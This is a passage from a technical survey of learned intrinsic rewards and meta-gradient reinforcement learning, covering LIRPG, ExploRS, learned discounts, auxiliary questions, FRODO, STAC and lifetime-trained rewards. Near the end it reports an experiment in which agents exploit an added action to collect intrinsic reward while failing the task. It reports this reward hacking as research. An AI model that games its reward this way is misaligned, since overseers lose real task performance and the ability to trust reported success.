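The second set of experiments used five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that restricts how far each update can change the policy. Zheng and colleagues made the tasks harder by accumulating the extrinsic reward and delivering the total only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The intrinsic reward was available at every step, so it could in principle guide learning between those deliveries.

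With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO in four of the five tasks, averaged over ten runs of a million steps each. It did worse than PPO in Ant, and the paper doesn't explain why, as one of its reviewers complained. LIRPG also beat the survival bonus in four tasks and roughly matched it in HalfCheetah.

These results are better evidence than the Atari scores, although they cover fewer tasks. LIRPG used the same settings for all five bodies, while the survival-bonus baseline used the best of four bonus values for each body, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline.

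In another test, the policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone, and the extrinsic reward affected it only through the outer loop. Compared with training on both rewards, the agent did about as well in three tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. A survival bonus by itself would fail here because it gives no incentive to move forward, so the learned reward must have contained enough information about the task for an agent to learn to move.

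### One task and one update ahead

The optimal reward problem evaluates a reward over the agent's whole lifetime, but LIRPG evaluates it after only one policy update. This short horizon causes several errors. For example, in the box experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, LIRPG couldn't have learned to reward opening the boxes while they were still empty, because every extrinsic return, and therefore the meta-gradient, would have been zero.

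LIRPG also ignores most of the influence that η has already had. The derivation treats the θ at the start of a round as a constant, although earlier intrinsic rewards helped to shape it. If $J$ is the objective of the inner loop, the full derivative after update $k$ is

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\eta} = \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\eta} + \Big(I + \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta^2}\Big)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta}$$

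where $I$ is the identity matrix. LIRPG keeps the first term and drops the second, which passes on the influence of all earlier updates and contains the Hessian.

The experiments also learned each reward on a single task, together with the policy that used it. The reward kept changing to suit the current policy, so the results don't show whether a finished reward could train a new agent from scratch. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) addressed that question by training rewards over agents' whole lifetimes and across many tasks.

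### A policy that responds to the reward directly

Stadie, Zhang and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, compared learning a reward to tuning a neural network's settings. A practitioner trains the network on one set of data and chooses the settings that give the lowest error on a separate validation set. In their comparison, the intrinsic return corresponds to the training error and the extrinsic return to the validation error. This let them borrow methods from research on automatic tuning, including one that avoids differentiating through the learning process.

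That method is to learn the best-response function, which takes η and gives the policy parameters that are best for the corresponding reward. If the agent has a good approximation $\theta \approx w(\eta)$, the meta-gradient is simply

$$\frac{dJ^{\text{ex}}}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ^{\text{ex}}}{d\theta} \cdot \frac{dw}{d\eta}$$

and no policy update appears in it. PGRD had a similar advantage, since its planner responded to a new reward immediately. A full best-response function would have to produce every weight in the policy network, so Stadie and colleagues made only a small part of the policy depend on η. The weights in the last layer of the reward network set the scale and offset of the signals in the last layer of the policy. During training they added random noise to η so that the policy would learn how to respond to a range of rewards. They also penalized differences between the intrinsic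 and extrinsic returns over short stretches of behavior, which kept the two on a similar scale.

They tested the method on MuJoCo tasks with the normal, undelayed rewards, using five runs per task. It reached a higher final score than PPO and LIRPG on every task, though on several it was behind for the first half of training. LIRPG, run with Zheng and colleagues' published code, didn't improve on PPO's final scores and was sometimes unstable.

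Stadie and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. That would fit both sets of results, because an intrinsic reward has less to add when the extrinsic reward already arrives at every step. But they chose not to test the delayed tasks because they considered reward delivered in a lump at regular intervals a poor imitation of reward that arrives only after real progress. So neither paper compares the new method with LIRPG in the setting where LIRPG did well.

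They also tested the terms of the meta-gradient separately on Hopper. The direct term above, used alone, did better than either the LIRPG term alone or all the terms together. This is surprising, since leaving terms out makes the gradient less exact. They suggest that the extra terms may add noise and pull in conflicting directions.

### Learners without a policy gradient

Both methods use the gradient of the policy with respect to its parameters, which Q-learning lacks because it picks actions by their Q-values. They also need extrinsic reward to train the intrinsic one, so neither helps an agent that hasn't yet found any extrinsic reward. *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) introduced ExploRS to deal with both problems. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024),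 gives the full derivation.

ExploRS replaces the real learner with a much simpler one, but only for the calculation. The simple learner stores a separate number θ(s, a) for every state and action, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. Its policy gradient has a known form: the derivative of the return with respect to θ(s, a) is μ(s, a) A(s, a), up to a constant factor. μ(s, a) is how often the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better the return is after $a$ than the policy's average from $s$.

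This form appears twice in the meta-gradient. In the policy update, the advantage comes from the rewards the agent trains on, and if the simple learner considers only the immediate intrinsic reward, the part that depends on η is the reward for $a$ minus the average over all actions. In the evaluation, the advantage comes from the extrinsic reward. ExploRS evaluates it at the current policy instead of the updated one, which saves a correction like LIRPG's. Multiplying the two and adding up over states and actions gives

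$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} \approx \alpha \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)^2\, A^{\text{ex}}(s,a)\; \nabla_\eta\Big[r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s,b)\Big]$$

The formula no longer contains the derivative of the policy. The update raises the intrinsic reward of actions that led to better extrinsic results than the alternatives in the same state, and lowers it for actions that led to worse results. The agent can estimate every term in the formula from its episodes and action probabilities, whatever algorithm produced them.

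In the bandit, each arm has μ = 0.5. The extrinsic advantage and the derivative of the bracket are both 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. Each arm contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. This is about twice the earlier figure of 0.0615 because the simple learner has a separate parameter for each arm. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since the outer loop multiplies the result by a step size.

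Because of this simplification, ExploRS calculates how a reward would affect the same imaginary learner for every agent, even though the optimal reward depends on the agent's limitations. The real agent affects the formula only through its current behavior and results. Like LIRPG, ExploRS accounts for the effect of only one update.

To help an agent that hasn't found any extrinsic reward, ExploRS adds an exploration bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. Devidze proves how much this matters for a simplified learner in a chain of states. The agent starts at a point with $n_1$ states to its right and $n_2$ to its left, and the only reward is at the far right end. With 20 states on the right and 40 on the left, the bounds on the number of steps needed to learn the best policy are:

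- at least 524,288 on average with the extrinsic reward alone;
- at least 524,288 on average with the learned intrinsic reward added;
- 1,240 with the exploration bonus added;
- at most 62 with both added.

The learned reward does not change the bound on its own, because there is nothing to train it on until the agent reaches the right end by chance. The bonus gets the agent there, and the learned reward then spreads the information quickly.

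Devidze's experiments used a chain of this size, a grid of four rooms, and a line on which the agent has to pick up the right key before going to the goal. The chain experiments included a Q-learning agent as well as a policy-gradient one. Agents trained with ExploRS learned better policies than agents trained with either of its two parts alone or with the other baselines. Some versions of the tasks also had a distracting reward of 0.01, compared with 1 at the goal. In these versions, learned rewards without an exploration bonus sometimes hurt performance. In the key task, for example, agents that used them did worse than agents with no added reward, probably because the learned reward reinforced the habit of collecting the small reward.

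The experiments use small environments and don't compare ExploRS with the original LIRPG algorithm, because the baseline labeled LIRPG was a variant built on the formula for the simple learner. They do support combining a learned reward with an exploration bonus. Other researchers have since tried this combination with LIRPG itself, training teams of agents with PPO, LIRPG and a novelty bonus in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

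## Learning discounts and prediction targets (2018–2020)

Unlike LIRPG, which learns new rewards, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) keeps the task's own rewards and learns how to add them up. It learns only two meta-parameters, the discount γ and the parameter λ, but its derivation covers any number of updates and any differentiable part of the learning rule. Within two years, related groups had used the same approach to learn extra prediction tasks and entire training targets.

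### The discount and λ as meta-parameters

The network that predicts returns in an actor-critic agent such as A2C is called the value function, $v_\theta(s)$, and its weights are part of θ. The agent can use its prediction in place of rewards it hasn't received yet, a shortcut known as bootstrapping, and λ sets how heavily it relies on the shortcut:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(S_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}\big]$$

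This λ is unrelated to LIRPG's weight on the intrinsic reward. With λ = 0, the agent counts one real reward and takes the rest from its prediction, while with λ = 1 it uses only real rewards. Early predictions can be badly wrong, but real rewards vary from one episode to the next, so the best λ depends on how good the predictions are.

Choosing the discount factor γ involves a similar compromise. Many algorithms learn faster with a low γ, but if it is too low, the agent ignores later rewards that matter. Some designers therefore start with a low γ and raise it by hand as the agent improves.

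The return is computed from both numbers by simple arithmetic, so it is easy to differentiate with respect to either one. When the maze robot reaches the exit on its third step, its return is γ², and the derivative with respect to γ is 2γ, or 1.8 at γ = 0.9. With the earlier step size of 0.1 and log-probability derivative of 0.5, dθ′/dγ is 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.09.

### Why the outer loop needs its own discount

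If the outer loop maximized the return computed with the same γ it was adjusting, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 would raise the robot's return for a right turn from 0.81 to 1, even if the policy stayed the same. After the update above, this direct effect contributes about 0.92 to the derivative with respect to γ. The effect through the improved policy contributes 0.09 × 0.2, or about 0.018, which is roughly fifty times smaller. The outer loop would therefore push γ toward 1 whether or not this helped the robot learn. In a task with only penalties, it would push γ toward 0, where later penalties no longer count.

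Xu and colleagues avoid this by computing the outer objective $J'$ with fixed reference values, η′ = (γ′, λ′). The learned η can then affect $J'$ only by changing the policy. They measure $J'$ on the next batch of experience, which the agent did not use for the update. LIRPG evaluates each update on the batch that produced it, which can distort the estimate, as the bandit example showed. To avoid collecting extra data, Xu and colleagues also swap the two batches, updating on the second and evaluating on the first.

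The designer still has to choose γ′, the discount that defines success, but the method separates it from the discount that is most useful for learning.

### The derivative over several updates

LIRPG ignores the influence that η had on earlier updates. To include it, let $f_k(\theta_k, \eta)$ be the change that update $k$ makes, a gradient step of size α. The derivative $d\theta_{k+1}/d\eta$ is then the direct effect $\partial f_k/\partial\eta$ plus the earlier derivative $d\theta_k/d\eta$ multiplied by $I + \alpha H_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the inner objective. The Hessian appears because a change in the starting parameters also changes the gradient at the starting point. Beginning with $d\theta_0/d\eta = 0$ and applying this rule $M$ times gives

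$$\frac{d\theta_M}{d\eta} = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} (I + \alpha H_{M-1})\cdots(I + \alpha H_{k+1})\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \eta}$$

Each term is the influence of η on one update, carried through all later updates. No updates follow the last one, so its term is just $\partial f_{M-1}/\partial\eta$.

A single prediction θ that moves toward a learned target η shows the Hessian's effect. The update is θ ← θ + 0.1(η − θ). The Hessian is −1, so each new update multiplies η's influence through earlier updates by 0.9. The derivative dθ/dη is 0.1 after one update, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, and it approaches 1 because the prediction converges to the target. A calculation that considers only the latest update gives 0.1 after every update.

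For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues replace the whole matrix $I + \alpha H_k$ with a single number μ between 0 and 1, and keep a running total called a trace:

$$z_{k+1} = \mu z_k + \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \eta}$$

In the example, μ = 0.9 happens to give the exact derivative, while μ = 1 makes the trace grow forever. In a real network, the curvature differs by direction, so no single μ is right for all directions. The decay also reduces the influence of old terms. The formula assumes that η stays fixed, but in practice η keeps changing, so old terms describe the effect of settings the agent no longer uses.

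For the Atari experiments, Xu and colleagues set μ to 0, so the meta-gradient accounts for only the latest update. Their results therefore support using this short-sighted derivative, which LIRPG also uses.

### Two small chains and 57 Atari games

Xu and colleagues first learned a separate discount γ for each state in a ten-step chain. Odd-numbered steps always gave a reward of 0.1, and even-numbered steps gave a random reward averaging zero. With γ′ = λ′ = 1 in the outer objective, the learned discount was high in the states with reliable rewards and low in the noisy ones. A low discount cuts off the return there, which keeps the noise out of earlier predictions. In a second chain, they learned a λ for each state, which was low in states the agent visited often, where its predictions were accurate, and high elsewhere.

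On Atari, they used one γ and one λ for the whole game, because state-dependent values had brought no significant benefit in preliminary tests. The base agent was IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. They trained a separate agent on each of 57 games for 200 million frames. The scores below are medians over the games, scaled so that 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player. With "human starts", each test episode begins from a position in a recorded human game. With "no-op starts", it begins with a random number of idle moves, as in training.

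| What the agent learned | Human starts, reference 0.99 | Human starts, reference 0.995 | No-op starts, reference 0.99 | No-op starts, reference 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ only | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ only | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| Both | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

The reference discount is fixed. It is the agent's own discount or, when the agent learns γ, the one in the outer objective. Raising it by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 increased IMPALA's no-op score by 65 points, and learning both γ and λ added another 30. On human starts, the corresponding gains were 68 and 81 points. Learning λ alone made little difference.

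The most convincing result is the 280.9 percent for a learned γ with a reference of 0.99. Xu and colleagues also tried fixed discounts of 0.998 and 0.999, and none of the four fixed values exceeded 257.1 percent. The learned discount did better even though the outer loop evaluated it with a reference that was a poor choice for training. However, each fixed discount was used for all 57 games, so some of the advantage may come from choosing a different value for each game instead of changing it during training.

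Changing the discount also makes the value function's predictions wrong. If it has learned to predict returns at γ = 0.9 and γ rises to 0.99, its predictions are far too low. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the current γ and λ to the policy and the value function as extra inputs. When they removed this input from the agent that learned γ, its score on human starts fell from 267.9 to 183 percent, below plain IMPALA. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test in new code, and the agent that learned γ without the input scored only three points below the paper's own IMPALA. With the input, learning γ and λ gave 280.6 percent, close to the original result. The extra input clearly helps, but the large drop without it may have depended on details of the original code.

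### General value functions

An ordinary value function predicts one thing, the discounted sum of future rewards. A general value function can predict the discounted sum of any signal. The signal is called the cumulant, $c$, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the examples of whether a loud bang just occurred and whether a tree is visible. The discount can depend on the state, as in the first section:

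$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[c_{t+1} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,c_{t+2} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,\gamma(S_{t+2})\,c_{t+3} + \cdots \;\Big|\; S_t = s\Big]$$

The cumulant, the discount and the policy π together define a question about the future, and $V(s)$ is the answer. Suppose a robot's cumulant is 1 on every step, and γ is 1 everywhere except at a door, where it is 0. If the door is four steps away, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, because the zero discount ends the prediction when the robot arrives, even though the episode continues. The question is therefore "How many steps will it take to reach a door?" With the same discount, if the cumulant were 1 only when the robot hits a wall, the question would be how many collisions to expect on the way.

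Such predictions can help even if the agent never uses them to choose an action. The early layers of its network, called the encoder, turn raw images into a compact description, from which the later layers compute the policy. If the same encoder must also support a prediction about doors, it has to learn to represent doors, and it can do so before the robot has ever found the exit. Researchers usually write these extra predictions, called auxiliary tasks, by hand, and a badly chosen one may teach the encoder things that are useless for the main task.

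### Learning which questions to ask

Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) learned the questions by meta-gradient in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*. Their agent has two networks. The answer network, with parameters θ, contains the encoder, the policy, the value function and the answers to all the questions. The question network, with meta-parameters η, takes the next few observations as input and outputs a cumulant and a discount for each question, typically for 128 questions. These future observations are available because the agent waits for them to arrive before training on them, and it doesn't need the question network to act. Each question uses the agent's current policy.

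Let $L^{\text{main}}$ be the ordinary actor-critic loss on the extrinsic reward, and $L^{\text{ans}}_\eta$ the error in the answers. The inner loop reduces both:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big(L^{\text{main}}(\theta_k) + L^{\text{ans}}_\eta(\theta_k)\big)$$

After $M$ such updates, each on new experience, the outer loop changes η to reduce the sum of $L^{\text{main}}(\theta_1), \ldots, L^{\text{main}}(\theta_M)$. This sum excludes the error in the answers because the question network could lower that error with trivial questions, such as the future sum of a signal that is always zero. Summing over all the updates favors questions that help quickly. Using only the last loss also worked but was less stable.

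Veeriah and colleagues unrolled all $M$ updates, usually ten, and backpropagated through them instead of using the trace. This gives the full derivative over those updates without writing out a Hessian.

In the strictest test, the encoder learned only from answering the questions, and the main task trained just the final layer, which computed the policy and value from the encoder's output. Agents with learned questions found optimal policies both in a four-room grid, where the agent had to collect two objects in the right order, and in Puddleworld, where it moves around a continuous square. Agents with random questions, or with the single hand-written task of predicting the next reward, found notably worse policies. On six Atari games, the learned questions beat all the hand-written tasks, most of which led to almost no learning. In Gravitar and Frostbite, they also beat an IMPALA agent whose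 encoder had trained on the main task for 200 million frames. But training the encoder on the main task was generally faster.

Performance depended heavily on the number of unrolled updates. In both small environments, unrolling one or two updates produced useless policies. Results generally improved up to 25 updates and were worse again at 50, possibly because the estimates became noisier. One update was enough for Xu and colleagues but not here, probably because a better γ changes the policy's next update, whereas a better question first has to improve the encoder, and the policy then needs time to exploit the improvement.

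Veeriah and colleagues then trained the encoder on both the answers and the main task, the usual setup for auxiliary tasks, and tested the agent on all 57 Atari games. To find where auxiliary tasks help most, they ranked the games by the gain from pixel control, a hand-written task about changing parts of the screen. In the top ten, the learned questions gave large gains over IMPALA in six games, small gains in two and losses in two. They also beat pixel control on these games, even though the ranking favored it. Across all 57 games they were only competitive with the hand-written tasks, so the clear advantage is limited to games where auxiliary tasks help.

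These experiments provide little evidence about the value of learning discounts, because Veeriah and colleagues set the discounts by hand in the small environments and always learned them together with the cumulants on Atari. The system in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) learns only the cumulants and uses the main task's discount for every prediction.

### Learning the target itself

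Xu and colleagues (2020) replaced the return altogether. In their algorithm, FRODO (Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online), a network takes a stretch of experience as input and outputs one number per step. The agent uses this number wherever an actor-critic update would use the return, so it replaces the effects of the reward, γ and λ together. After five inner updates, the outer loop evaluates the agent with an ordinary return. Unlike most fully learned update rules, the network learns during one agent's lifetime on one task.

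FRODO can rediscover bootstrapping. In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling pellet and is rewarded only at the end. In the inner loop, the network received only three steps at a time, too few to play perfectly without predictions of what comes later. It also received the agent's value predictions, but had to learn how to use them. The agent still learned to catch every pellet. In a second test, the agent had to predict returns in a random walk where the reward at one end switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. FRODO's predictions were more accurate than those learned from standard λ-returns at all six values of λ that Xu and colleagues tried.

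On the 57 Atari games, FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but finished with a clearly higher median score. Each run lasted 16 billion frames, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments.

Tests on eight of the games showed that FRODO depends on two design choices. When the network output a loss instead of a target, the agent did poorly in every game. A target always pulls the prediction toward some number, while an arbitrary loss can push it away without limit. The other choice was a penalty in the outer loop for targets that violate

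$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

FRODO's penalty pushed its learned targets toward satisfying the equation that defines an ordinary discounted return. A moderate penalty greatly improved the scores. Removing it made learning slower and less stable, while making it ten times larger made the results significantly worse. FRODO's large-scale success therefore relied on a strong hint from human designers, although its learned targets still differed substantially from IMPALA's in every game but Pong.

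### Tuning many settings at once

Zahavy and colleagues kept the standard form of the actor-critic update but learned nearly all of its hyperparameters. Their self-tuning actor-critic (STAC) adjusts γ, λ and the weights of the three loss terms, which train the value function, improve the policy and keep it from becoming too predictable. The outer loop uses IMPALA's original loss with fixed hyperparameters, plus a penalty on changes in the policy.

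STAC also learns how to correct for old data. IMPALA's learner usually receives experience after the policy has changed, so it applies importance weights, capped at 1 to limit noise. The hard cap is difficult to tune by gradient, so STAC mixes the capped and uncapped weights in learned proportions. If the mix is 90 percent capped, a weight of 3 becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The learned proportions stayed close to full capping early in training and moved toward uncapped weights later.

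An extended version, STACX, adds two more policies and value functions that share the encoder. Each has its own learned settings, including a discount, but they serve only as auxiliary tasks and never choose the agent's actions. STACX raised the median score on the 57 Atari games from IMPALA's 243 percent to 364 percent after 200 million frames, averaged over three runs. Scores rose steadily as Zahavy and colleagues let the agent tune more of its settings. In simulated control tasks scored out of 1,000, self-tuning raised the average from 217 to 389 when the agent observed positions and speeds directly, and from 108 to 202 when it learned from images.

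In the training run that Zahavy and colleagues describe in detail, the main policy's discount settled at the reference value of 0.995, while the auxiliary policies' discounts drifted lower. Zahavy and colleagues report the same pattern across games. This suggests that most of the gain came from the other settings and the auxiliary tasks rather than from a better discount for the acting policy. Lowering the reference discount γ′ still hurt STACX in two of the five games where they varied it, though less than it hurt IMPALA.

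### Recent uses in trading and offline learning

In *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) applied Veeriah and colleagues' method to a PPO agent that trades stocks. The question network outputs cumulants and discounts for predictions about the market. They trained the agent on daily prices from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the following 15 months in four markets. It earned more than plain PPO in all four, including 21.8 percent a year against 15.7 percent on Dow Jones stocks. The number of unrolled updates again affected performance, with total returns of about 14 percent for one update, 28 percent for twenty and 23 percent for fifty. But the test covers a single short period and assumes that trades never move prices, so it is weak evidence about real profits.

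*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) introduces RAPO, a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions out. Such an agent has to balance actions it estimates to be good against actions that appear in the recordings. RAPO learns the coefficient that sets this balance by making a trial update, scoring it on another batch and differentiating through the update. The outer loop can't measure the real return without an environment, so it uses the agent's own value estimates. RAPO also trains one policy for acting and another for computing value targets, each with its own coefficient.

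On 15 standard tasks, RAPO averaged 83.0 points, compared with 61.2 for the algorithm it builds on. When Cho and colleagues retrained the two policies with the final learned coefficients fixed from the start, the average was 78.4. The remaining gap may not be due to adaptation during training, because they chose RAPO's outer step size separately for each task based on its final scores. With one step size for all tasks, RAPO averaged about 78, so constant coefficients did about as well once RAPO had learned them.

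## Rewards trained over an agent's whole lifetime (2019–2020)

LIRPG evaluates a reward after one policy update, and the question network's longest unroll covered only fifty updates. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, by LIRPG's three creators and five colleagues, returned to the optimal reward problem's measure, the agent's performance over its whole lifetime.

Each lifetime begins with a task drawn at random from a family of related tasks, and with a policy whose weights are random. The agent trains for many episodes, and at the end of the lifetime it loses its policy. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime, so whatever the system learns about the family has to end up in η. The outer loop maximizes the average lifetime return:

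$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T},\,\theta_0}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r^{\text{ex}}_{t+1}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the task, $\theta_0$ the random starting policy and $T$ the number of steps in the lifetime. The sum continues across episodes, but the policy trains only on the intrinsic reward, and its returns stop at the end of each episode as usual.

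The reward network is recurrent, meaning it has an internal memory that it updates at every step. Its input is the history of states, actions, extrinsic rewards and episode endings in the lifetime so far, so it can reward the first visit to a square and not the tenth. LIRPG's network couldn't do that because it received only the current state and action.

### Paying for information

An action that makes the current episode worse can still raise the return over the whole lifetime. In the Random ABC task, the agent moves around a small room with three objects, and an episode ends when it reaches one of them or after ten steps. Each lifetime has its own rewards for the objects, which stay the same for all 50 episodes. The reward is between −1 and 1 for A, −0.5 and 0 for B, and 0 and 0.5 for C.

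If only one episode counted, the best choice would be C, which gives 0.25 on average, while A gives 0. An agent that always picks C earns 12.5 over an average lifetime. An agent that tries A and C once each and then always picks the better one earns about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes, or about 19 in total. Trying A earns 0.25 less on average than picking C, but the agent makes up the difference within two later episodes. An outer loop that maximized the episode return would count that initial shortfall but not the later gains, so it would lower the intrinsic reward for visiting A.

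The policy can't follow this plan on its own, because its input shows the room but not the value of A in an earlier episode. The reward network has that information in its memory, so it can reward A first, then C, then whichever turned out better. Ordinary policy-gradient updates then adjust the policy to follow these rewards.

### Five updates and a value function

At step $t$, the policy parameters $\theta_t$ result from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far. Seen from the outer loop, the learner and its policy are therefore one large policy that chooses actions based on the whole history, with η among its parameters. The ordinary policy gradient applies to this large policy, and the chain rule separates out the part that passes through the updates:

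$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G^{\text{life}}_t\, \nabla_{\theta_t}\log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\, \frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta}\Big]$$

$G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the extrinsic return from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime. It includes rewards that result from later updates, so an action also gets credit for the experience it provides for those updates.

Computing $d\theta_t/d\eta$ exactly requires backpropagating through the whole lifetime, which can contain thousands of updates. The team instead unrolled N = 5 updates at a time, changed η, and continued the same lifetime from the current policy. In the Empty Rooms task, each update uses eight steps, so five updates cover 40 steps, less than half of the longest possible episode.

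The return is also a problem, because measuring it would take the rest of the lifetime. The team estimated it with a lifetime value function, $V_\phi(\tau)$, a second recurrent network that takes the history τ and predicts the extrinsic return still to come. The estimate combines $n$ real rewards with a prediction of everything after them:

$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, r^{\text{ex}}_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n\, V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

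This works like bootstrapping with an ordinary value function, except that the prediction continues past the end of the episode. In Random ABC, once the agent has tried A, it collects more reward on average over the rest of its lifetime. The value function can learn this, so the visit to A gets credit almost immediately instead of dozens of episodes later.

The value function supplies the missing rewards but not the missing derivatives. If an intrinsic reward changes the policy in a way that matters only twenty updates later, the derivative over five updates doesn't include that effect. The outer discount of 0.99 per step also limits the horizon to about 100 steps. That covers at least ten episodes of Random ABC but is far less than a lifetime in any of the experiments, so the term "lifetime return" slightly overstates the horizon.

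### Four grid worlds

The team trained a separate reward for each of four task families, using 64 parallel lifetimes and 200,000 updates of η. They gave the finished reward to new agents and averaged the results of 30 runs. For comparison, they trained some agents on the extrinsic reward alone and others with a hand-designed exploration bonus.

In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find an invisible goal in four connected rooms. The goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the extrinsic reward or the hand-designed exploration bonus. The learned reward drew the agent to unvisited squares until it found the goal, and then only to the goal. The exploration bonus kept the agent exploring even after it found the goal, because the bonus's formula doesn't account for there being only one goal.

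In Random ABC, the agents came close to a hand-written strategy used as an upper bound, which goes to A, then to C, and then repeats the better one. In one example, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The intrinsic reward favored A in the first episode, C in the second, and A again from the third onward. It was negative for B throughout, because B is never worth visiting.

Key-Box adds a key, which the agent must pick up before it can open any of three boxes. The boxes have the same range of rewards as the objects in Random ABC, and the key gives no reward. All positions change in every episode, so there are more than three billion possible states. Over lifetimes of 5,000 episodes, agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration, while agents with only the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. The reward network had learned that the agent needs the key, which is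 true in every lifetime.

In the last task, Non-stationary ABC, one of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swap every 250 episodes over a lifetime of 1,000. Agents with the learned reward recovered from each swap faster than the others. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for the current best object turned negative, which made the policy more random and therefore quicker to change. The learned reward used memory to do this, but the swaps came on the same schedule in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward would work if a change came at an unexpected time.

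None of the comparison agents carried anything over from earlier lifetimes, so their results mostly show how valuable that prior experience is. Gathering it also required a lot of training data. For Random ABC, 200,000 updates with 64 lifetimes, five policy updates and four steps per policy update come to 256 million steps. A lifetime there lasts at most 500 steps, so the reward network trained on the equivalent of at least half a million lifetimes.

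The team also tested the method with parts removed. Without the lifetime history, performance fell sharply in all four tasks, as one would expect, since each requires the reward to reflect something that happened earlier. Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return lowered performance in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC, but not in Empty Rooms, probably because searching for the goal there never requires giving up a reward in the current episode.

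### New actions, new learners and a stronger rival

A trained reward can teach agents that differ from the ones it was developed with. In Random ABC, the team swapped left with right and up with down in one test, and added four diagonal moves in another. New agents still learned well from the old reward in both tests, because it depends on how the state changes rather than on the action taken. The reward was trained with actor-critic agents but also worked for Q-learning agents.

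But when nothing about the agent changed, a method called RL² did better than the learned reward. RL² trains a recurrent policy across many lifetimes to maximize the lifetime return, so the policy adapts to a new task through its memory, without further weight updates. It performed well from the first episode, whereas an agent with a learned reward starts with a random policy and has to learn even how to cross the room. By the end of the lifetime, the two performed about equally well. The learned reward did outperform MAML, which learns starting weights that a policy can quickly adapt to a new task.

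RL² and MAML both did badly when the actions were reversed, because their policies had learned which actions to take rather than where to go. Neither can be used if the new agent has extra actions or learns by Q-learning. On this evidence, a designer who will always use the same agent has little reason to choose a learned reward over RL². The advantage of a learned reward is that it can serve many different agents.

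RL² trains the policy itself on results from several episodes, and later work has applied this approach to language models. *MAGE* (2026) uses one discount within an episode and another across episodes, and rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) counts how many times the model completes the task in a sequence that can contain several episodes.

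An old reward may not remain reliable when the agent gets new actions. The diagonal moves were harmless because they only moved the agent, but Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a riskier addition. His reward has only twelve parameters, which he found by black-box search instead of a meta-gradient. It gives the agent four "needs", satisfied by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. The reward is the resulting drop in a weighted sum of the squared needs, and the agent trains on this plus the task reward.

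On a task not used in the search, the success rate averaged over training was 46 percent with this reward, below 1 percent with the task reward alone, and 77 percent with a hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door. On one of the original tasks, Metoyer added an action that set all four needs to zero. The success rate fell from 83 to 14 percent, which was about half the rate of agents with no intrinsic reward. The agents with the extra action still collected nearly the maximum intrinsic reward.

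No one has run this test on a reward trained by meta-gradients over agents' lifetimes. But such a reward is also learned only from its training environments, and it would not have been trained on actions that interfere with its inputs.

### Learning what to practice

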